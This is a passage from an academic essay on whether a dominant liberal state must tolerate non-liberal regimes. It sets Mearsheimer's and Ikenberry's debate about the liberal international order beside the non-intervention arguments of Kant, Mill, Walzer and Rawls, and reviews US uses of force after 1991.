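Offering membership on conditions also differs from imposing a regime because the country itself decides whether to join and can refuse without punishment. Norwegian voters rejected membership of what is now the European Union in 1972 and again in 1994. Norway kept its trade with the bloc and its own political system, and nobody threatened it.

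Slovakia shows how membership conditions can influence a country's politics without force. In 1997 the European Commission advised against opening membership talks with Slovakia because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was undermining democratic institutions. His opponents formed a government after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined both NATO and the European Union in 2004. Outsiders had given Slovaks more reason to remove Mečiar, but Slovak voters and parties made the decision. In Iraq, by contrast, a foreign army removed the government without giving Iraqis a choice.

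Loans to countries in crisis are harder to classify. A government about to run out of foreign currency cannot easily refuse an emergency loan, whatever its conditions. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, Jennifer Pitts accuses the United States of using international institutions to impose austerity on weaker countries for the benefit of multinational companies. If she is right, some of the governments whose consent Ikenberry relies on had no good alternative.

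Many of the order's institutions admit countries regardless of how they are governed. Deudney and Ikenberry argue in *Liberal World* (2018) that most require only that members accept the status quo and can keep their commitments. Such institutions protect state sovereignty and solve problems that dictatorships and democracies share. The Soviet Union worked with the United States through the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox. China, Iran and Russia signed the Paris climate agreement.

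This is better evidence of toleration than anything about NATO, because a liberal state objects to these regimes. Chatham House (2025), however, lists a commitment to democracy and the rule of law as one of the order's three defining principles, along with open trade and multilateral cooperation. Each description fits part of the order. A dictatorship can join the climate agreement, and China joined the World Trade Organization as a one-party state, but the European Union requires applicants to be democracies.

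E-International Relations' *Hegemony and Diversity in the ‘Liberal International Order’* (2020), an essay on the order's critics outside the West, traces much of their resentment to this mixture. Supporters present the order as open to all, yet it also serves the interests and identity of the Western states that lead it. A country may be welcome to trade with those states while they still regard its political system as a mistake. That is compatible with toleration, which requires an objection to the thing tolerated, but the country has reason to wonder how long the toleration will last.

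### Restraint and imposition within liberalism

Georg Sørensen, a Danish political scientist, thinks liberals disagree about what their principles require abroad. In *A Liberal World Order in Crisis* (2011) he distinguishes a liberalism of restraint, which stresses non-intervention, respect for other societies and cooperation, from a liberalism of imposition, which tries to spread liberal values, by force if necessary. He connects the two to different ideas of freedom. If being free mainly means that others leave you alone, a liberal state should leave other countries alone too. If it means having the conditions to direct your own life, a liberal state may feel obliged to create those conditions for people who lack them.

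Mearsheimer makes a similar distinction between modus vivendi and progressive liberals, but he thinks the progressives have won permanently. Sørensen sees the tension between the two as part of liberalism and doubts that either side can sustain a world order on its own. Restraint alone does little for people under brutal governments, but imposing liberalism violates the freedom it is supposed to spread.

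The lawyer Gerry Simpson found the same split in international law. His article "Two Liberalisms" (2001) contrasts "Charter liberalism", which treats states as equal members of the United Nations however they are governed, with "liberal anti-pluralism", which gives states different standing according to their internal politics. Charter liberals value diversity among states much as liberals value diversity among citizens within a state. Anti-pluralists reply that states are not persons, and that respecting a dictator's sovereignty can mean abandoning the people he rules.

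Ikenberry is usually closer to restraint. His *A World Safe for Democracy* (2020) takes its title from Woodrow Wilson's speech asking Congress to enter the First World War, and presents liberal internationalism chiefly as a way to build a world where liberal democracies can survive. Dictatorships can exist in that world if they do not endanger the democracies. Ikenberry thinks Wilson's own attempt relied on too few institutions. Quillette (2025) cites his judgement that the order of 1919 had few champions. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Wilson expected nations to cooperate without clear incentives.

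But in 2006 Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, proposed something closer to imposition, a "concert of democracies". According to The Nation's *For Liberal Internationalism*, if China and Russia refused to give up their vetoes on the Security Council, the democracies would claim the power to authorise the use of force themselves, including invasions to topple regimes. The essay objects that this abandons the older liberal internationalism of the UN Charter, which protected sovereign states against invasion whether or not they were democracies.

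The proposal also shows that a liberal state can practise strategic restraint and still be intolerant of states that are not liberal. The United States would have bound itself to some extent, because it would still have needed other governments to agree before it acted. But only liberal governments would have had a vote, and the countries they might invade would have had no say.

Mearsheimer and Ikenberry both recommend "restraint", but Mearsheimer means that the United States should intervene less, while Ikenberry means that it should stay heavily involved and accept rules as it does so. Deudney and Ikenberry criticised the case for intervening less in a 2021 article, "Misplaced Restraint". A hostile reply, The National Interest's *The Plight of the Foreign Policy Realists*, quotes their complaint that its advocates are "united in opposing the project of American liberal internationalism".

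### Was the Cold War West a moderate liberal order?

Jack Snyder, in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, agrees with Mearsheimer that the United States overreached after the Cold War, but not that liberalism made this unavoidable. His evidence is the Western order before 1989. Its economic side, which political scientists call "embedded liberalism", combined open trade with welfare states and government management of the economy that protected citizens from the worst shocks of world markets.

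Snyder argues that the Western order during the Cold War was liberal without being dogmatic. It made room for French nationalism within NATO and gave the United States special privileges. Washington supported friendly dictators and paid little attention to human rights elsewhere. The Western economies still outproduced the Soviet bloc, and their democracies became more stable. Snyder sees nothing in liberalism that prevents a return to these methods, although he doesn't want to go back to 1955 in every respect.

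Mearsheimer gives four replies. His first is that the order was realist at its core, and that the pragmatism Snyder admires is what a realist would expect from a state with a dangerous rival. This is convincing about support for dictators but less so about the economic institutions, because the Bretton Woods conference that designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank met in July 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an American ally and sent a delegation. Mearsheimer also finds it hard to see how an order can be both liberal and realist, but governments often have more than one reason for signing a treaty.

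He adds that the order depended on the Soviet threat, so American leaders could not have continued the same policy once the threat had gone. This is the strongest objection to using Snyder's example to predict what an unrivalled state will do, and Snyder concedes much of it. He writes that unipolarity allowed liberal states to indulge their ideological inclinations, and he expects moderation to return when unipolarity ends. The Cold War West is good evidence that a liberal state can be moderate when it has a rival, but poor evidence of how one would behave without a rival.

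Mearsheimer also complains that Snyder never explains why American leaders went wrong after 1991, and so cannot be confident that they would do better next time. Snyder says only that liberals were "dizzy with success". That explanation is thin, but it leaves open that the leaders went wrong partly because they believed democracy would take root easily, as it had in much of Eastern Europe. Mearsheimer neglects this possibility here. If it is right, experience could correct them even if they had no rival.

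Mearsheimer expects any order built to contain China to be realist, as the Cold War order was. If the United States ever became unrivalled again, he thinks a modest liberal policy would probably grow into liberal hegemony. This prediction restates his theory more than it supports it, because the only evidence for it is the case he and Snyder dispute.

### Porter's charge of coercion

Patrick Porter, a realist at the University of Birmingham, thinks Snyder and Ikenberry defend an order that never existed. In *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020) he argues that the United States kept order by methods that liberals condemn, including spheres of influence, wars, threats and trade protection. He accepts that American dominance was more liberal than earlier empires, but he thinks the word "liberal" misdescribes how it worked and encourages American leaders to attempt transformations that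 end badly, such as the rapid market reforms in Russia in the 1990s and the wars of regime change.

In a roundtable on the book with Porter (Craig, Drieschova and colleagues, 2021, *H-Diplo*), Kjølv Egeland adds evidence from Europe, where Ikenberry's case ought to be strongest. The United States stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in allied countries with their governments' consent, but the agreements were largely secret and public support was limited, so voters often had no chance to consent. As late as 2013, two former Dutch prime ministers faced threats of prosecution for confirming that such weapons were in the Netherlands.

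*Liberal Leviathan* depends on Ikenberry's distinction between an empire, which commands, and a hegemon, which leads through rules that it also obeys. The critic in The Nation doubts this distinction because the British Empire often ruled indirectly through local elites, and the United States has often used force when negotiations failed. The critic also points out that Ikenberry's account of the Cold War fits only Japan and part of Western Europe, since Washington worked with dictators in Greece and Portugal.

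Porter's defenders and critics mostly agree on these facts. William Wohlforth, who shares Porter's realism, answers that Ikenberry and similar scholars always knew that the United States bullied allies and supported dictators. He says they took power politics for granted and tried to explain what it could not, such as the unusual number of strong institutions. He thinks the order was still the most liberal international order there has ever been, and that nobody can judge whether it worked by counting only its harms. In *Liberal World*, Deudney and Ikenberry complain that critics attack a straw man, since liberals recommend legal limits on power because they expect people to seek it.

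Alena Drieschova replies that the order was never only American. Latin American states adopted a declaration of human rights before the United Nations did in 1948, and African leaders and diplomats promoted the doctrine that outsiders have a responsibility to protect people from mass atrocities. Porter concedes this. Drieschova also argues that rules can matter even when a powerful state breaks them. A law against murder doesn't prevent every murder, but it changes how everyone else reacts to one, and a state that breaks international law usually damages its reputation.

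Under Porter's stricter test, the rules bind the strongest state only if it mostly obeys them even when it would prefer not to. The United States has sometimes passed this test on trade. President Bush imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and withdrew them in December 2003 after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The United States failed the test over Nicaragua, when it rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

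The European Union had threatened to retaliate over steel with tariffs on more than two billion dollars' worth of American goods. Nicaragua could do nothing comparable. Two cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that the rules restrain the strongest state mainly where other members can punish it for breaking them. Small, unfriendly regimes rarely can, so the rules are weakest in the cases that matter most for toleration.

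### When the leader turns against the order

*After Victory* explains how an order can outlast its leader's decline. But since 2025 the United States has turned against the order it led while remaining the strongest state in the world. In a February 2026 interview, Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that a collapse had become more likely than when he defended the order's durability in 2018. He said the second Trump administration is deliberately trying to dismantle the order, and cited Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that the order no longer serves American interests.

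Ikenberry still expects most of the institutions to survive. He distinguishes American hegemony from the wider order of rules, which could in principle continue without it. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the countries of Western Europe have their own reasons to keep the institutions working, and China wants to preserve open trade even though it rejects liberal democracy. He said a US president can hollow out NATO but cannot formally leave it without Congress. But he admitted that the order has worked best when a powerful state saw supporting it as in its own interest.

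On Ikenberry's theory, the damage to trust is harder to repair. In 1999 he and Deudney argued that the openness of American politics reassured allies, who could follow and influence what Washington did. Allies now know that an election can bring back a president who rejects the whole arrangement and can do a great deal by executive order. Ikenberry wants Congress to take back control over tariffs and security. He also thinks a deeply divided country will find it hard to make lasting promises, even under a friendlier president.

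Donald Trump's threat to Denmark over Greenland early in 2026 tested how well allies could restrain an American president. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former American ambassador to Moscow, credits European unity, the stock market, Congress and public opinion with making Trump back down. In *The International Order Is Not Dead Yet*, he sees some hope for the order in this, although he thinks the episode did real harm. Denmark had partners willing to stand with it and sympathisers inside the United States, advantages that an unpopular dictatorship would lack.

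*Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, predicts that the order will break into overlapping regional orders with weaker universal institutions at the centre. If that happens, the institutions that admit every kind of regime are most at risk.

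## What liberal philosophers say a liberal state must tolerate

If shared institutions no longer restrain the strongest state, its own principles may still do so. Mearsheimer doubts this, because he thinks belief in universal rights pushes a powerful liberal state towards regime change. But Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill, Michael Walzer and John Rawls all thought a liberal state must leave many unfree countries alone. They gave different reasons, some of which weaken as a state grows stronger.

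### Kant on republics and force

Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) as an imaginary treaty for ending war. Its fifth "preliminary article" forbids any state to "forcibly interfere in the constitution and government of another state". Its first "definitive article" requires every state to be a republic, by which he meant one with free and equal citizens, a representative legislature and a separate executive. He expected republics to be more peaceful than states whose rulers could go to war without giving up their own pleasures.

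Under the two articles, every state should become a republic, but no state may force another to become one. The two are consistent if states become republics through internal reform.

Desch argues that Kant allowed republics to change other regimes by coercion. He starts from Kant's view that states with no common law above them live in a "state of nature", under constant threat of war, and have a duty to leave it. Kant writes that each people "can and ought to demand" that others join it in a constitution guaranteeing everyone's rights. Desch adds that liberals derive a state's sovereignty from the individuals who formed it, so a state that does not represent its people has no claim to be left alone.

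Desch also relies on Kant's idea of an "unjust enemy" in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), a state whose public conduct follows a rule that would make peace impossible if every state followed it. He takes this to mean any state that fails to embrace republicanism.

The text of *Toward Perpetual Peace* mostly contradicts him. Kant lists the fifth article among the laws that hold whatever the circumstances, and he makes no exception for despots. His one exception is a country that has split into two parts, each claiming to be the whole state. An outsider may help one of them, because there is no longer a single state to interfere with. Until a conflict reaches that point, Kant says, outside powers that interfere violate the rights of a people that is only struggling with its own troubles.

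Kant holds that states may demand that others join them under a constitution, but this constitution is a federation to keep the peace among them and gives them no right to inspect how each is governed. He even denies that states may force one another to join, although individuals in a lawless condition may force one another to live under common laws. He explains that states already have laws of their own and have "outgrown" that kind of coercion.

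Kant also writes that other countries cannot demand that a despotic state give up its constitution while it is in danger of being swallowed up by its neighbours. This passage would make little sense if the state had already lost its protection by being despotic.

Kant's idea of the "unjust enemy" supports Desch's argument less than he thinks. In 1795 Kant wrote that neither side in a war can be declared an unjust enemy, since that would require a judge and states have none. He accepted the term two years later, but his example was a state that breaks public treaties, so a despot who keeps his treaties does not fit the definition.

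In 1797, however, Kant allowed for regime change in one situation. States that unite to defeat an unjust enemy may not divide up its territory, but they may have its people adopt a new constitution that makes war less likely. This comes close to what the Allies did in West Germany after 1945. Carl Schmitt and Brian Orend have claimed that such passages make Kant a theorist of just war. Santiago Oropeza (2023) disagrees, because practical reason, for Kant, still prohibits war as such. On either reading, the permission depends on how the defeated state treated other states.

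The international relations scholars Kenneth Waltz and Michael Doyle also read Kant as a non-interventionist, though Desch notes that Doyle admits to "ambiguities". Their reading fits the text better than Desch's, but Desch may still be right about Kant's influence. He found no direct evidence that Woodrow Wilson read the essay, and traces its effect on Wilson through a group of British liberals and two former presidents of Harvard. People who learn Kant's ideas second-hand can easily remember that every state should be a republic and forget his rule against force.

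At the time, the rule protected a republic. Prussia and other monarchies had gone to war with revolutionary France, and Prussia made peace with it only in 1795. Kant also thought nobody should force a people back under its old constitution after a revolution, even if the revolution had been illegal.

Kant's objection to one state ruling the rest applies whether or not that state is liberal. He argued that as a government extends its borders, its laws lose their force, and the result is a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapses into anarchy. He preferred even a world of separate states in constant danger of war. This reason for restraint grows stronger as one state pulls ahead. Kant hoped that a powerful and enlightened republic would become a centre that other states chose to join, which is close to Ikenberry's picture of American leadership.

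### Mill on winning one's own freedom

Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), calls an aggressive war fought for an idea as criminal as one fought for territory or revenue. He also argues that, as a general rule, a free country should not intervene to help people who are already fighting their own rulers for free institutions, even if it could help them win.

His first reason is that the only good test of whether a people is ready for free government is whether enough of them will work and risk their lives to get it. A people that does not value freedom that much will soon lose it, either to the new government or to some general. His second is that people who fight for freedom grow attached to it and learn to put their country's interest above their own.

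Mill considered the objection that people cannot learn the habits of freedom under tyranny and so must first be free. He thought this objection would be decisive if intervention really made them free, but he expected that freedom given by foreigners would not last.

He allowed several exceptions:

- A free country under threat from a coalition of despots may treat the liberals in those despots' countries as its allies.
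- A country that has beaten a despot in a defensive war may refuse to make peace with him and insist on another ruler.
- Neighbours may demand an end to a long and evenly balanced civil war, as European powers did between Holland and Belgium.
- A free country may help a people held down by a foreign army.

The last of these became the best known. In 1849 the Hungarians were close to winning their war against Austria when Russia sent troops to defeat them. Mill thought Britain would have been right to declare that it would help the Hungarians if Russia helped Austria. He wrote that "intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent." He hoped that some free and powerful nation would announce that no state could send soldiers against another state's rebels. He predicted that this nation would soon lead an alliance of free peoples too strong for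 the despots to defeat.

On this view, a dominant liberal state would stop other powers from interfering and otherwise let each people settle its own affairs, which is very different from what Mearsheimer expects it to do. In a purely domestic struggle, Mill permits a free country to offer only "the moral support of its opinion", which would rule out paying for a foreign opposition's campaign. He is harsher about helping governments against their own people, saying that a government that needs foreign support to make its citizens obey ought not to exist. His rule would have barred Britain or the United States from arming a friendly dictator against a revolt.

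But his test of fitness is hard to accept, because people can value freedom highly and still lose to a government with tanks. By his test, the Hungarians were fit for freedom because it took a foreign army to beat them, while the Chinese protesters whom their own army crushed in 1989 had not yet shown that China was ready.

Mill's rule also depends on a prediction that free governments imposed from outside will not last. He says only that intervention can "seldom" be right, and Doyle stresses how far Mill's arguments both for and against it rest on consequences. If a powerful state learned to build free governments that lasted, Mill's first reason would no longer apply. Only his point about the value of the struggle would remain, and it is doubtful that this could justify leaving millions of people under a tyrant. Whether imposed governments last is an empirical question. If they usually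 fail, the rule holds, but a more capable state might one day make them last.

### The people Mill left out

Mill applied all of this only to "civilized" nations, such as those of Christian Europe. "Barbarians have no rights as a nation", he wrote, except a right to treatment that would help them become one. In a passage of the essay later reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off outside the Roman Empire. He had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

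In the full essay Mill defends Britain's annexation of the Indian kingdom of Awadh in 1856. British troops had long protected its ruler from his own subjects, so Mill held Britain responsible for the ruler's misgovernment. That follows from his principle about tyrants who depend on foreign arms. In Europe the principle would have called for Britain to withdraw its troops and let the people deal with the ruler, but Mill concluded that Britain should take over Awadh. In 1857 much of Awadh joined the Indian revolt against British rule.

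Beaumont and Li argue that Mill accepted paternal rule over a people he considered less civilised but rejected wars of aggression to acquire it. This reading makes him more consistent, but the distinction did not protect Awadh, because the British army was already there. Jennifer Pitts, in a book that Doyle cites, points out that Mill classed both nomadic tribes and large bureaucratic empires as barbarians. Earlier liberals such as Adam Smith had assumed that all peoples reason in much the same way. Kant condemned European states for treating the inhabitants of America and other places they seized as if they "counted as nothing".

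Mill's example shows how a strict rule of non-intervention can coexist with an empire, since he let the stronger country decide whom the rule covered. A later philosopher who separates societies that deserve toleration from those that don't has to explain why his distinction is less open to the same abuse.

### Walzer's presumption

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, took up Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) but dropped the test of fitness for freedom. He held that a people has a right to work out its political life for itself, whether or not it is ready for liberal government. In "The Moral Standing of States" (1980), he argued that foreigners should presume a "fit" between a community and its government, because they usually know too little about its history and loyalties to judge whether it has the government its people would accept.

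The presumption binds only foreigners. Citizens who think their government is a tyranny may rebel against it, so a government that its own people consider illegitimate can still have a claim not to be invaded.

Walzer argues that the presumption fails in three situations. A community within a state may be fighting for independence and have shown that it has enough support. A foreign army may already have intervened, in which case another state may act to restore the balance, as in Mill's Hungarian example. Or a government may be massacring or enslaving people, which makes it absurd to speak of their self-determination. His example of this third situation is East Pakistan in 1971, where the Pakistani army was killing large numbers of Bengalis. India defeated the Pakistani army and withdrew its own troops from the new state of Bangladesh soon afterwards.

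Doyle (2009), in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention*, thinks that the case for intervention should extend beyond these three situations, and that anyone who makes it needs better criteria for when intervention will do more good than harm. Walzer accepted the Allies' decision to replace the Nazi regime after the Second World War, but he thought the United States should have negotiated with Japan, whose government he considered an ordinary enemy, unlike Germany's.

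In his article, Walzer also considers whether a state should change another country if it could do so without effort or sacrifice. He imagines an Algeria whose revolution has ended in a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in local culture. Sweden has a chemical that, added to the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats and leave them with no sense of loss. Walzer thinks Sweden should not use it, since the Algerians would lose a political life that was their own.

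Most people will agree that Sweden should not use the chemical, but perhaps for a different reason from Walzer's. The chemical rewrites people's minds without their consent, which would be wrong to do even to a single Algerian. Suppose instead that Sweden could disable the secret police overnight without harming anyone or changing any Algerian's beliefs. The objection to brainwashing would no longer apply, and it would be much less clear that Sweden was wronging the Algerian people, some of whom might vote for the religious party anyway. Under Walzer's presumption, Sweden should still hold back, but the case for doing so would depend largely on how little Sweden understands about Algeria.

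### Rawls's five kinds of society

The liberal philosopher John Rawls gave the fullest account of toleration between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He sought principles for the foreign policy of a liberal people and sorted societies into five kinds.

| Kind of society | What distinguishes it | What a liberal people owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | Elected government and equal basic rights for citizens | Equal standing and non-intervention |
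| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its members | Equal standing, with no pressure to become liberal |
| Benevolent absolutism | Respects human rights but gives its members no real part in political decisions | Non-intervention, though not equal standing |
| Burdened society | Peaceful, but lacks the traditions, skills or resources to govern itself well | Help until it can manage its own affairs |
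| Outlaw state | Aggressive, or violates basic human rights | No toleration; criticism, sanctions and, in grave cases, force |

To count as decent, a people must pursue its aims through diplomacy and trade. Its laws must protect human rights and impose duties that its members can recognise as moral, rather than as commands backed only by force. Its judges and officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common good. Members need not have a vote, but they must belong to groups that the government consults and be able to object, and officials must answer their objections with reasons.

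Rawls invented a Muslim country, Kazanistan, to illustrate this. It does not separate religion and state, and only Muslims may hold the highest offices. Members of other faiths may practise freely and serve as senior officers in the army. The rulers interpret jihad in a spiritual sense and have no plans for conquest. The government consults every group, including minorities, before important decisions. Rawls does not think Kazanistan is fully just, but he thinks a liberal people should treat it as an equal.

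Rawls's list of human rights is deliberately short. It includes the right to life, including the means of subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced labour, personal property, equal treatment of similar cases under the law, and enough liberty of conscience to protect religion and thought. It leaves out the right to vote and full freedom of speech. In a note he accepts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, more or less, as human rights proper. That range excludes freedom of expression, which is in Article 19, and the right to take part in government, which is in Article 21.

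Desch, commenting on an earlier version of Rawls's theory from 1993, says it allows liberals to tolerate only regimes that embrace liberal values such as individual human rights. This is a fair worry about any theory that sets conditions for toleration. But a society that reserves its highest offices for members of one religion and holds no elections has not embraced liberal values in any ordinary sense, and protection from slavery and massacre isn't peculiar to liberalism.

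### Why treat a decent people as an equal?

For Rawls, tolerating a people means accepting it as a full member of international society as well as refraining from military, economic or diplomatic pressure. Cohen's definition requires only restraint on principle. Rawls also thinks that a liberal government should not offer other peoples subsidies for becoming more liberal, although private citizens may raise money for that purpose.

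Rawls argues from a thought experiment in which representatives of different peoples choose the rules of international conduct without knowing their own people's size, resources or strength. He thinks liberal peoples would choose equality, non-intervention, respect for human rights and a ban on war except in self-defence or in grave cases of human rights abuse, and that decent peoples would choose the same rules. The representative of an unrivalled power would not know that it was unrivalled. He could not favour a rule that let the strong remake the weak, because his own people might be weak.

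Rawls also gives reasons that do not depend on the thought experiment. People are attached to their own culture and take part in its public life, and denying their society respect can humiliate them and make them resentful. A decent society can also reform itself. Liberals who believe, as Rawls did, that their system is better should be confident enough in it to expect others to come to see its advantages if nobody bullies them.

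The point about resentment is partly practical, and a very strong state might decide it could live with the resentment. But the argument from equality rests on what a state could accept if it did not know how strong it was, so greater strength gives the state no new reason to reject the rule. Greater strength does make the rule easier to ignore.

### Three regimes by Rawls's tests

An imaginary mountain kingdom has an official church to which the king must belong. Provinces, trades and religious minorities send spokesmen to an assembly, which can object to royal plans and receives a reasoned reply. Newspapers need a licence, there are no national elections, and the country has been at peace for decades. The kingdom is a decent people by Rawls's tests, so a liberal government may say publicly that it would prefer elections, but it may not restrict trade to obtain them.

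Suppose a single ruler governs a rich port city with honest courts and freedom of worship. The city threatens nobody, but the ruler makes his decisions without consulting anyone. Rawls calls such a state a benevolent absolutism. Other states may not invade it, and it may defend itself if they try. It is not an equal member of international society because its ruler does not consult the people, but Rawls says little about what it loses as a result.

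The last example is a small republic that holds competitive elections every four years and gets on well with its neighbours, but forces an ethnic minority to work unpaid on plantations. Despite its elections it is an outlaw state, because freedom from slavery is on Rawls's list of human rights. He discusses a similar case, a society modelled on the Aztecs that keeps slaves for human sacrifice. Rawls thinks other peoples should first explain to this society that it cannot share in trade and cooperation while it does this. If the abuses are extreme and sanctions fail, he thinks they may use force, even though the society endangers nobody outside it.

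Real dictatorships are often harder to classify. A one-party state does not violate Rawls's list of human rights merely by censoring the press. If it also jails editors after sham trials, it violates the rights against arbitrary arrest and to a fair hearing, in Articles 9 and 10 of the Universal Declaration. Most dictatorships imprison some of their critics this way, so few are likely to qualify as decent, and it may be significant that Rawls had to invent his example of a decent people.

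Rawls's principle of toleration, then, gives most existing dictatorships little protection. His separate requirement that the abuses be grave and that milder pressure be tried first does protect them from invasion, but a liberal government could follow Rawls and still impose sanctions on dozens of countries.

### The cosmopolitan objection

Cosmopolitan philosophers in this debate hold that only individual persons ultimately matter in international justice, and that states and peoples matter only for their sake. They object that Rawls extends to regimes a toleration that liberals owe to persons. When a liberal government accepts Kazanistan as an equal, it treats the rulers with respect, but this does not help a Kazanistani Christian who wants to be prime minister or a Muslim who wants a vote.

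Charles Beitz argued against comparing states to persons in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). A person's freedom matters because a person has a life to lead, but a state is an arrangement that some people run and others live under. He thought a state's claim to be left alone depends on whether its institutions are just, or would become just without interference. In his view, outsiders could intervene in a state that met neither condition only if they were likely to make it more just without excessive harm to others.

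Kok-Chor Tan's *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000) argues that Rawls applies toleration inconsistently. At home, Rawls tolerates nonliberal religions and ways of life, but not a government that denies citizens equal rights. A church may refuse to ordain women because its members can leave and the state still protects them. Kazanistan's rulers, by contrast, hold state power over people who have no one else to appeal to. Rawls therefore seems to tolerate abroad the kind of government he rules out at home, while claiming to apply the same principle.

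The strongest Rawlsian reply is that foreign pressure is also an exercise of power. Liberals limit what a government may do to its citizens because it must be able to justify its power to the people subject to it. A country that coerces another exercises power over people who have no vote in its elections. Kazanistanis who dislike their own rulers may also dislike rule by foreigners, and the foreign government has no procedure for finding out whether they do. This reply works well against invasion and sanctions. It gives less support to Rawls's stronger claim that a liberal state should not even reward reform, since the recipient can refuse a reward.

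Rawls also answered that cosmopolitans assume what they need to prove. They think foreign policy should move every society gradually towards liberalism, but this depends on the claim that only liberal societies are acceptable, which is the point at issue. He thought one had to work out how a decent society would treat its members before dismissing it. Dissenters in such a society would have their human rights, a right to object and be answered, and a right to emigrate. A decent people must allow emigration and even assist it.

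Neither Rawls nor Tan has quite settled the case of a Kazanistani who wants a vote. Rawls is right that she has a voice and can leave, but Tan is also right that no citizen of a liberal state would accept these as a substitute for equality. Much depends on whether her society has really consulted people like her, which is hard for outsiders to learn.

Liberal philosophers disagree less about force. Tan treats whether a regime is unjust and whether to intervene as separate questions, and wants liberal states to criticise decent peoples openly and encourage them to change. By Cohen's definition, a government that only argues with them is still tolerating them. Fernando Tesón is much more willing to permit force. He regards governments as agents of the people, so a tyrant has no standing to object when outsiders remove him, although the outsiders must still avoid disproportionate harm. He defended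 the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a humanitarian intervention.

Tesón's position therefore comes closest to the liberalism that Mearsheimer fears. Tesón believes in universal rights, and also that only governments that respect those rights are sovereign and that outsiders may enforce those rights. Kant, Walzer and Rawls each reject at least one of these two further beliefs. A strong state that wanted to start a crusade could still cite a respected liberal philosopher in its support.

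### Who decides which states are outlaws

Mill's theory requires someone to decide which peoples are civilised, Walzer's requires someone to recognise a massacre, and Rawls's requires someone to tell a decent people from an outlaw state. An unrivalled power would in practice make these judgements itself, even when it had something to gain.

Kant thought punishment between states made no sense, because punishment requires a superior and states are equals. He also proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once it became public. A large state that announced a plan to absorb a small neighbour, for example, would drive the smaller states into an alliance or provoke other powers that wanted the territory. But he warned that being able to announce a policy does not make it just, since "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims". An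 unrivalled state could announce which governments it meant to remove and still succeed in removing them.

Rawls proposed that liberal and decent peoples create a common forum, inside the United Nations or outside it, to form a shared opinion of regimes that violate the rules. This is better in one respect than the concert of democracies that Ikenberry and Slaughter suggested, because non-liberal societies would help judge other non-liberal societies. But the forum could only advise a state stronger than all its other members together.

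Rawls did not assume that liberal states would judge honestly. He noted that the United States had helped to overthrow elected or partly democratic governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and that officials can plead national security when their real motive is economic. He also wrote that a liberal society becomes an outlaw state if it fights for wealth, power or empire. By his principles, then, even the strongest liberal state could lose its claim to toleration. Since nobody could impose sanctions on it, losing that claim would matter only to its own voters and courts.

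The theories differ in how much they rely on the judgment of a biased state. To apply Rawls's test for decency, outsiders must judge whether foreign officials sincerely believe in their own laws and listen to the groups they consult. A government that wants a pretext can always answer no. Walzer's exception for massacre and enslavement depends on facts that journalists, refugees and satellite photographs can confirm, so a powerful state's lies are easier to expose. His rule leaves many ordinary tyrants in place, which cosmopolitans criticize, but it makes it harder for a state judging its own case to deceive itself.

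## Did the United States crusade for liberal government after 1991?

Mearsheimer's theory assumes that the United States tried to turn as many countries as possible into liberal democracies between the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 and Donald Trump's first election in 2016. Jennifer Pitts doubts that it did, and if she is right, there is much less for the theory to explain.

### Where the United States used force

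The table lists the main occasions in that period when the United States attacked another government or threatened to. It treats the Bosnian Serb authorities as a government because they controlled much of Bosnia. It leaves out Somalia, where President George H. W. Bush sent troops in 1992 to protect food deliveries, because Somalia had no working government.

| Year | Target | Main stated aim | Did an attempt at democracy follow? |
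|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Haiti's military rulers | Return the elected president to office and stop the flow of refugees | Yes |
| 1995 | Bosnian Serbs | Stop attacks on Sarajevo and other protected towns | Yes, elections in 1996 |
| 1998 | Sudan and Afghanistan | Strike al-Qaeda after its bombing of two American embassies | No |
| 1998 | Iraq | Weaken weapons programmes after Iraq obstructed inspectors | No |
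| 1999 | Yugoslavia | Stop Serbian attacks on Albanians in Kosovo | Yes in Kosovo, under UN administration |
| 2001 | Afghanistan | Destroy al-Qaeda's bases and punish the Taliban for sheltering it | Yes, elections in 2004 |
| 2003 | Iraq | Disarm Iraq, free its people and defend the world from danger | Yes, elections in 2005 |
| 2003 | Liberia | Make President Charles Taylor leave and end a civil war | Yes, elections in 2005 |
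| 2011 | Libya | Protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces | Yes, elections in 2012 |
| 2013 | Syria | Deter the use of chemical weapons | No |

Haiti was the only intervention in which restoring an elected government was the first stated aim, and President Bill Clinton also wanted to stop Haitians from fleeing to Florida by sea. When George W. Bush announced the invasion of Iraq, he named disarming the country first and freeing its people second. The other stated aims concerned terrorism, weapons, or violence against civilians. If a crusade means starting a war to install a democracy, the United States did this once or twice in twenty-five years.

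The last column fits Mearsheimer's argument better. Elections followed in all seven places where the old rulers fell or lost territory, usually with American help. Pitts points out in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues that during the Cold War the United States helped topple elected leaders in Iran, Congo and Chile, then helped install or support authoritarian ones. After 1991 it no longer seemed content to remove a government and leave a friendly general in charge.

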